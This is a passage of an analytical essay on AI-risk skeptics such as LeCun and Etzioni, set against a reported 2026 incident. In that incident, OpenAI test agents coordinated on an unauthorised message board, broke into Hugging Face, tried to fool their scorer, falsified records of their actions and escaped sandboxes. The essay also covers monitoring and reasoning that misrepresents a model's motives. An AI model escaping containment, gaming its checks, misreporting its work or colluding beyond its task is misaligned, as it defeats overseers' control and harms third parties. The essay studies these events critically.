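LeCun has no finished machine to test, so his confidence that engineers will make one safe rests largely on what they have done with other technologies. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he used his favourite example, the jet engine. He imagined people in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand passengers on it without testing it and hoping it wouldn't blow up. He thinks people who expect a superintelligent machine to escape as soon as someone turns it on are picturing something equally stupid. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

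LeCun's jet engine comparison is a good answer to people who conclude that a problem has no solution because they can't think of one. Most passengers couldn't explain why turbine blades don't snap, but the blades hold. However, LeCun also told TIME that engineers hadn't begun to solve the equivalent problem for superintelligent AI. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect success eventually, but not a reason to expect it before superintelligent AI arrives. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's air safety had killed thousands of passengers.

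In July 2025, LeCun told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up (dig.watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). If that chance were one in ten million per flight, and there were 100,000 flights a day, a jetliner would blow up about every 100 days. If AI systems carried out a billion tasks a day at the same risk per task, about 100 of those tasks would endanger someone every day. The size of each failure matters even more, because AI agents that share what they learn can fail together, whereas one exploding jetliner doesn't make others explode.

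Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass careful tests before governments allow it, and that chatbots aren't subject to such rules because their risk is tiny. But agents that can run programs and use the internet are riskier than chatbots. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. New jet engines, by contrast, obey the same thermodynamics as earlier ones.

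### Laws, and machines that enforce them

LeCun also told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people claim, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people. Legislators can't foresee every crime, but they can amend a law that isn't working, though this can take a long time. England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, owners bricked up windows to pay less, and Parliament didn't abolish the tax until 1851. The owners satisfied the rule in a way Parliament hadn't wanted, much as the coffee robot does when it locks the door.

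Laws also depend heavily on things outside their text. Most people don't want to poison their neighbours, judges can ask what a law was for, and the police are collectively stronger than almost any criminal. Engineers would have to build equivalents for a machine. LeCun's empathy guardrail would play the role of ordinary decency, and defensive AI systems the role of the police.

In 2019 LeCun claimed that a machine built only to stop another would always win, given similar computing resources. "Always" is too strong, because an attacker may need only one gap that the defender missed. But defenders who own the building where the machines run can also watch everything that happens in it and turn off the power. OpenAI already relies on such monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects AI models to do most of its security work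 soon, including defence against other models. Its monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a defending machine may need far less than LeCun assumed.

Part of that monitoring is reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Research by Anthropic scientists and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help the people protecting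 computer systems more than it helps attackers.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for learning from experience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from adoption, when organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to reorganise production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

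Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Outside researchers discovered this, which supports the essay's view, but by then hundreds of American hospitals had installed the tool.

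Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give a machine power over important matters until it had proved reliable in minor ones, so a machine that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. They don't want safety to depend on a model behaving well, so they would limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor it and install fail-safes. Above all, they want society to be resilient, meaning able to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer this to confining powerful AI to a few companies, because that would create single points of failure.

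In a guide to the essay that September, they explained that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. Their reassurance therefore depends on powerful AI arriving slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

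Slow adoption also offers little protection inside the AI companies, which start using their own models immediately, often before release, however cautious other users such as hospitals are.

### When people can learn from failure

Flying became safe through trial and correction because it met four conditions:

- Failures were visible. Nobody can overlook a missing airliner.
- They were survivable, at least for everyone who wasn't on board.
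- They were reversible, in the sense that an airline could ground its fleet until engineers had repaired the fault.
- Airlines and manufacturers had an incentive to fix them, because frightened passengers stay at home.

Even ordinary technologies can fail to meet these conditions. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The damage to children's brains was hard to see, and the additive was profitable. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so only in 2021.

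A capable AI system could hide its failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with unwanted goals would have a reason to behave well until its developers could no longer correct it. If so, a good record in minor tasks would not show that it was safe to trust with major ones. Even without deliberate deception, correction can select for faults that escape notice. If a model has 100 bad habits and the tests reveal 80, it will pass every test once developers remove those 80, but it will still have the other 20.

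Russell told Pinker in 2020 that tests could not cover everything a very powerful machine might do. Bengio wants to remove an AI's motive for hiding anything. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. So he shares some of LeCun's faith in engineering, but he wants the solution in place before anyone relies on trial and error.

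The argument about survival concerns the first failure that people can't recover from. Suppose a new technology has 50 hidden faults, and each is discovered only when it causes an accident. If every accident kills 100 people, 5,000 people die before the technology is safe. If each accident also has a 2 percent chance of ending civilization, the chance that civilization survives all 50 is only about 36 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance per accident, it rises to about 95 percent, but a 5 percent risk of ending civilization is still far too high.

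LeCun expects the early accidents to be small. He told Thompson that progress would be gradual and that engineers would start with machines about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would give them time to learn how to make smarter ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers would still have to apply the lessons from weaker systems to the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and those lessons would have to work the first time. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. If such a threshold exists, their argument holds however gradually engineers approach it. The danger of crossing it depends on how well safety methods for weaker systems work on stronger ones, and there is still very little evidence about that.

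Reversing a failure could be harder with software than with aircraft. An airline knows where all its planes are, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. LeCun favours releasing models openly so that more people can look for faults and fix them, but open release also makes failures harder to reverse.

Companies have an incentive to fix faults, but acting on it can reduce how much work they can do. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing a task needs, a company with 120 units of computing power can do 100 units of monitored work, while a rival with the same computing power can do 120 without monitoring. Customers may prefer the safer company, as they do with airlines, but only if they can tell which one it is.

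### The break-in at Hugging Face

In June 2023, LeCun told reporters that people were not stupid enough to give "infinite power" to AI systems without first testing them thoroughly in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023). Three years later, the most serious AI incident so far began in OpenAI's sandboxes.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with many of its usual safeguards turned off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about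 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small-scale falsification.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

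The incident only partly met the conditions for learning, because the failure was visible but people were slow to see what it meant. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, security staff dealing with an outage rebuilt the service the agents were using. This wiped the board, but the staff did not realise its importance. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

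People easily survived the failure and could reverse most of the damage by replacing passwords and rebuilding servers, but they couldn't be sure of retrieving the private test data that some agents had copied to a public page. OpenAI had an incentive to act. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Aviation also learns from accidents through investigators who don't work for the airline. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions, but say that in drafting the report they took into account that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR has since called for fuller independent inquiries. According to The Decoder, these could take months and would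 examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

### "Totally preventable" or a "warning shot"

That October, LeCun told Fortune that the agents in the break-in had done exactly what people asked of them, in badly designed sandboxes, and that such incidents are totally preventable. He also told Forlini that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

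Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that it lay outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal. LeCun is right only if "what they've been asked to do" means the objective of passing the exercise. That reading also describes Russell's coffee robot, which does only what its objective requires. The agents collected passwords and administrator privileges, which are useful for almost any task on a computer. None of this required a wish to survive or to rule, so it is good evidence for instrumental convergence in a real system.

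Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to describe as doing what people asked. Agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, and some stopped working on their tasks. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. If a defensive AI meant to police other agents trusted them this readily, they might persuade it not to do its job.

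But the agents were under unusual pressure. Of the exercises discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. This fits the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, in which models broke rules much more often when they couldn't finish a task honestly. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during these exercises. That supports LeCun's view that ordinary safeguards can make AI much safer.

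OpenAI also concedes much of his claim about prevention. It was not running its monitors on these tests, and it says its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Engineers can explain how to prevent almost any accident after it has happened, but they would have to prevent one that might allow no second chance without that hindsight.

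OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It expects models from other developers, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Its account and LeCun's could both be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | If poor containment was the main cause | If more capable agents keep finding gaps |
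|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes after repairs | Escapes largely stop | Escapes continue by new routes |
| Newer models in the same sandbox | Escape no more often | Escape more often |
| Companies with excellent security | Have almost no incidents | Have incidents later than others |

The evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks, and that some observers noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. LeCun can attribute the incidents to carelessness at all three companies. But if leading companies are this careless, there is little reason to expect them to prevent such incidents just because they can.

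### Escape, pause and repair

The repairs were tested soon afterwards, on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

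This was a much better result than in July, when agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers for about eight days before OpenAI's alert. But it was also a new escape after two months of expensive repairs, through a gap that engineers had missed. LeCun would probably call that gap another piece of bad design. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said that it would not resume training the model involved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was by then calling for the whole industry to slow down.

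In November OpenAI published new rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each rule addresses something that went wrong in July or September, and aviation became safer through the same kind of correction. But a fast stop helps only if a person or a monitoring system notices the problem.

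A quieter case at OpenAI is better evidence that correction can work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, which a limited number of staff tried out. It failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, but failed. A much more capable model might succeed.

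LeCun still held this view when he spoke in Seoul on 12 October, three weeks after the second escape. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He argued that a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually across many fields.

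The July agents were nowhere near controlling humanity, but steady progress in individual models can produce sudden changes in what they do together. The new message board began on 8 July with one agent's request for help, and by 11 July about 700 agents were attacking another company. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous questions does not protect against this, because the agents acted without anyone asking them a dangerous question.

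LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jets, provided people set appropriate safety standards. Many aviation standards came from studying crashes. Two weeks before he spoke, OpenAI had said it was still working on a framework for its own safety standards.

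## Did the skeptics change their minds?

The article LeCun wrote with Zador in 2019 was largely about evolution. By October 2026, he was defending AI by citing fine-tuning and safety standards. A contrast like this could arise in three ways. LeCun and other skeptics may have changed their minds about whether machines can have dangerous goals. New skeptics may have brought new arguments while the earlier skeptics stopped commenting. Or the same people may have believed all along both that machines lack dangerous drives and that engineers will keep them safe, and changed only which belief they mentioned first.

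The dates of statements help to tell these explanations apart. If people changed their minds, they should have stopped using the old argument at some point. If newcomers changed the debate, they should mostly use the newer argument. If people held both arguments all along, the same person should have made both at about the same time.

### Etzioni's safety rules of 1994

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who later ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked for safeguards twenty years before he told the public not to fear AI. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that robots may not injure people. In one of its examples, a software agent told to get disk use below 90 percent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni called the paper "a call to arms" and wrote that society would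 reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

They proposed two kinds of rule. A "don't disturb" rule forbids the agent from ever causing a certain kind of damage, even if a person orders it to. A "restore" rule requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by recompressing files it had to open, but an order can override it. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks each of the action's effects against every "don't disturb" rule. Suppose a rule protects every file that isn't on a backup tape, and the agent is ordered to free some space. Before deleting a research paper that isn't backed up, it must copy the paper to tape, or else find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order.

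This is close to the strict version of LeCun's guardrails. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their method assumed the agent had complete and correct information, nothing else was changing the world, and every action had a predictable result. They also weren't sure that rules of this kind were the right way to represent harm. Asimov's law also requires robots to prevent injuries, and they pointed out that an agent that tried to do so might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

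In December 2014 Etzioni replied to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the extract in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he says that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it doesn't address the problem Etzioni had written about in 1994, because the agent that deleted the files was carrying out an order and had no purposes of its own.

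He also said that programs at the time couldn't pass science tests for ten-year-olds. Chatbots now pass them easily, so this is no longer a reason not to worry.

### The 2016 survey and the reply

Etzioni used both kinds of argument within a few weeks in 2016. In August he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, argued that learning systems can stray from their programmers' guidelines and that other AI systems should oversee them, according to the University of Washington's *We need AI guardians that adhere to human law and values* (2016). The headline of his 20 September article in *MIT Technology Review* was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) lists that article among the works of people who consider doomsday concerns unfounded.

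The article relied on a survey of fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. Etzioni asked them when AI would reach superintelligence, and 80 replied, which was 41 percent of those he had asked. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

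Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about timing in his survey, not danger. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the experts best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

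Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. Of the 80 respondents, 60 expected superintelligence eventually, and the other 20 answered "never." People who expect it in more than 25 years still have a reason to prepare, just as a 40-year-old who expects to retire in more than 25 years has a reason to save for a pension. Etzioni seems to have accepted something similar, since he told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a timescale of 50 to 100 years.

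His response in November was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that claims about risk need data. He didn't address Dafoe and Russell's main point, which was about misspecified objectives rather than malevolence.

### No goals "of their own"

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 article by Etzioni and his father in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contains both arguments. They wrote that machines, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own", and that it was hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. Later in the article they warned that driverless cars learn from experience and might decide to speed after noticing that other cars do. They wanted AI "guardians" to prevent this, and people with the power to shut down both the cars and the guardians. They admitted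 that nobody knew how to build a perfect system for guarding the guardians.

That September, Etzioni proposed three rules for AI in a newspaper article, which The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints. He thought Asimov's laws were elegant but ambiguous, because they don't explain what counts as harm. In Communications of the ACM's *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, he added two more rules and returned to the disk example from 1994, this time with an agent that deletes someone's doctoral thesis. His Murphy's Law of AI states that a machine will achieve the goal you give it whether or not you like the implications. He noted that even a rule as plain as "don't stab people" would forbid vaccinations.

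The words "of their own" make these statements consistent. A driverless car has no ambitions, but it does have a destination that someone else chose. The argument that AI could be dangerous requires only that a system have a goal, whoever chose it. Etzioni's denial was therefore narrower than it sounded. It didn't rule out danger from goals that people give machines, which he had been describing since 1994.

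In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) describes a recent debate with Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. They disagreed over whether the OpenAI agents' escape that summer was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Limiting access is the kind of guardrail Etzioni wanted in 1994. The point about companies counts against the argument that builders' own interests will keep AI safe.

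### Newcomers with older arguments

Not all skeptics who joined the debate later made the newer argument that safe AI will be engineered. In June 2023, when chatbots were already popular, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He added that people build, own and control AI, so even his flat denial included some trust in the people in charge.

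Earlier in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy, calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen credits AI with human virtues but treats it as mere code when someone mentions human vices. Jacobs has a point. Andreessen could answer that a program can behave compassionately without feeling anything, but by the same reasoning it could also behave dangerously.

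Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. This was a reasonable demand, and researchers have since met part of it with their shutdown tests. But no experiment on a computer could disprove his own claim that only living things can have goals, because he uses the word "goal" in a way that excludes computers regardless of what they do.

Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, wrote *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of alarm. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This contradicts LeCun and Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals. As a fallback, he argues that other powerful AI systems, aligned with people, could help fight a hostile one. LeCun had suggested something similar in 2019.

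### Who said what, and when

The table sets these statements beside those of LeCun, Pinker, Zador and Brooks. A dash means that the statement was mainly about something else.

| Who and when | Machine goals | Builders | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | An agent can carry out an order in a harmful way | They need a credible means of safety before releasing agents | Rules that override orders |
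| Brooks, 2014 | Machine learning gives machines no "intent" | Malevolent AI is probably centuries away | – |
| Etzioni, 2014 | AI won't act for its own purposes | – | – |
| Pinker, 2015 | Being smart is not the same as wanting something | – | – |
| Etzioni, 2016–17 | No goals "of their own", but machines can stray | Owners and makers must answer for what AI does | AI guardians, and people who can shut them down |
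| Pinker, 2018–20 | Goals and intelligence are separate | Nobody would put a single-minded machine in charge | Thorough tests before a system controls anything |
| Zador, September 2019 | No drive to dominate without evolution | – | Value alignment is "not a solved problem" |
| LeCun, September 2019 | No drive to dominate, but a reason to stay on until the task is done | Nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes | Safeguard terms that people can update |
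| Pinker, 2022–23 | Intelligence brings no "lust for domination" | Current methods might produce an "artificially stupid" network | Constraints that people can inspect |
| LeCun, 2022–23 | Fear of takeover projects human nature onto machines | People would test a system before giving it power | Hard-wired limits on every plan |
| Andreessen, 2023 | None, because AI is not alive | People own and control AI | – |
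| LeCun, 2025 | – | – | Submission to humans, and empathy |
| Franzen, September 2026 | A powerful enough AI will value humanity | People who misuse AI are the greater danger | Friendly AI systems to fight hostile ones |
| LeCun, October 2026 | OpenAI's agents did what people asked | Engineers designed the sandboxes badly | Fine-tuning and safety standards |
| Etzioni, October 2026 | – | Companies can't regulate themselves | Only the access a system needs |

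LeCun made both arguments in September 2019, when he shared the article about evolution and then defended safeguards in the comments beneath it. He made both again in June 2023, when he talked to the BBC about human nature and to other reporters about sandboxes. His choice of argument seems to depend more on the audience than on the year. He uses the argument from evolution with readers who have seen *The Terminator*, but he responded to Russell's mathematical example about objectives by discussing objectives.

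LeCun became more specific about guardrails between 2019 and 2025, but he was developing an argument he already had. That argument is now specific enough for other people to criticise.

He has come closest to giving up a premise on the question of self-preservation. By Russell's account, he used to deny that machines would have any reason to preserve themselves, but in the 2019 thread he accepted that the coffee robot would have a temporary reason to do so. This looks like a real but narrow concession, though the evidence for his earlier view is an opponent's summary.

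Pinker has changed his mind more openly, but mostly about how capable AI could become. He also admitted to Russell that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense. This admission doesn't change his view of machine goals, but it weakens his trust in the people building AI, which is the opposite of the supposed shift toward expecting engineers to make AI safe.

Zador and Brooks provide little evidence about whether skeptics changed their minds. Zador's article and comments date from the same month, so they show only that he could deny that AI would have a drive to dominate while thinking alignment was unsolved. Brooks's essay was mostly about how far away such machines were.

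The table is biased because journalists and opponents partly decided what these people talked about. A skeptic who was asked about killer robots in 2015 and about escaped agents in 2026 would seem to have changed arguments even if their beliefs had stayed the same.

### What divides the experts

For the study published in February 2025, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Of the 111 who replied, 66 percent were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

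People who believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool rather than an uncontrollable agent. The first belief resembles the early denials, and the second resembles the later trust in control. People seem to hold both, as LeCun does in his statements, which suggests that the later argument was not replacing the earlier one. If it had been, many people should have held only the later one. One respondent made Etzioni's 2014 argument in Bostrom's vocabulary, writing that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal" and that language models have no motivations.

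Familiarity with safety research was patchy. About 47 percent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 23 percent knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) that well, and 21 percent instrumental convergence. Those who knew these ideas were less skeptical:

| Belief | Agreement among those who knew the idea | Agreement among the rest |
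|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals (instrumental convergence) | 29% | 41% |
| People can always turn AI off (scalable oversight) | 15% | 41% |

Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The samples are too small to be strong evidence for this. About 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, so the gap between 29 and 41 percent is about three people. The gap for scalable oversight is wider, but safety researchers may account for much of it. About 26 people knew that idea well, and four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the four who agreed would be 25 percent of the remaining 16.

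People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the final questions. One short passage is a weak test, but if skeptics were unconvinced only because they hadn't heard the argument, one might expect reading it to have had a larger effect.

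Some skepticism is compatible with concern. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A skeptic who calls for safety research may therefore not have changed their mind.

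People with an interest in safety may have been more likely to answer Field's email. The same doubt applies to larger surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, criticises a survey by the research group AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell ignored her own invitation to take part because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

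Franzen cites a September 2026 poll of about 2,300 people, 64 percent of whom thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A think tank had accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI. The poll measured how worried people were, so it can't explain what divides experts.

### A concession, or the same view as before

People who fear AI have often treated a skeptic's interest in safety as a concession. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that "even Oren Etzioni" had acknowledged the long-term challenges. When LeCun presented his design in 2023 as an answer to the alignment problem, some people who fear AI considered it a victory that he was discussing the problem at all.

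LeCun told Russell in 2019 that he understood the argument but found it irrelevant to any machine that people would really build. If that account is accurate, he conceded nothing by proposing guardrails, because he had never denied that a badly designed machine would be dangerous. Etzioni could say the same, and he has better evidence for it in a 1994 paper.

LeCun's account fits most of the record, but it doesn't explain why he and Zador left instrumental convergence out of their article on why machines won't want to take over, an omission a commenter complained about at the time. They may have been addressing the fear they thought most readers had, but readers could have concluded that it was the only one.

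We can also test whether the denial mattered to a skeptic by seeing how their level of worry changes without it. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that machines won't develop dangerous aims, and 90 percent sure that builders would deal with such aims if they appeared. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If experiments lower their confidence in the first claim to 20 percent, the risk rises to 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. To get back to 1 percent, the skeptic would have to be almost 99 percent sure that builders would deal with dangerous aims.

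LeCun's worry has not visibly risen. In the 2023 post that Field cites, he put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and thinks many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push". Either he still believes that machines won't develop dangerous aims, or that belief never had much to do with his estimate. His remark that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people asked suggests the latter, since he is blaming the people who designed the sandboxes, and that explanation doesn't depend on machines' aims. If he is right that he gave nothing up, his confidence has depended on engineers since at least 2019, and the argument from evolution was never the main reason for it.
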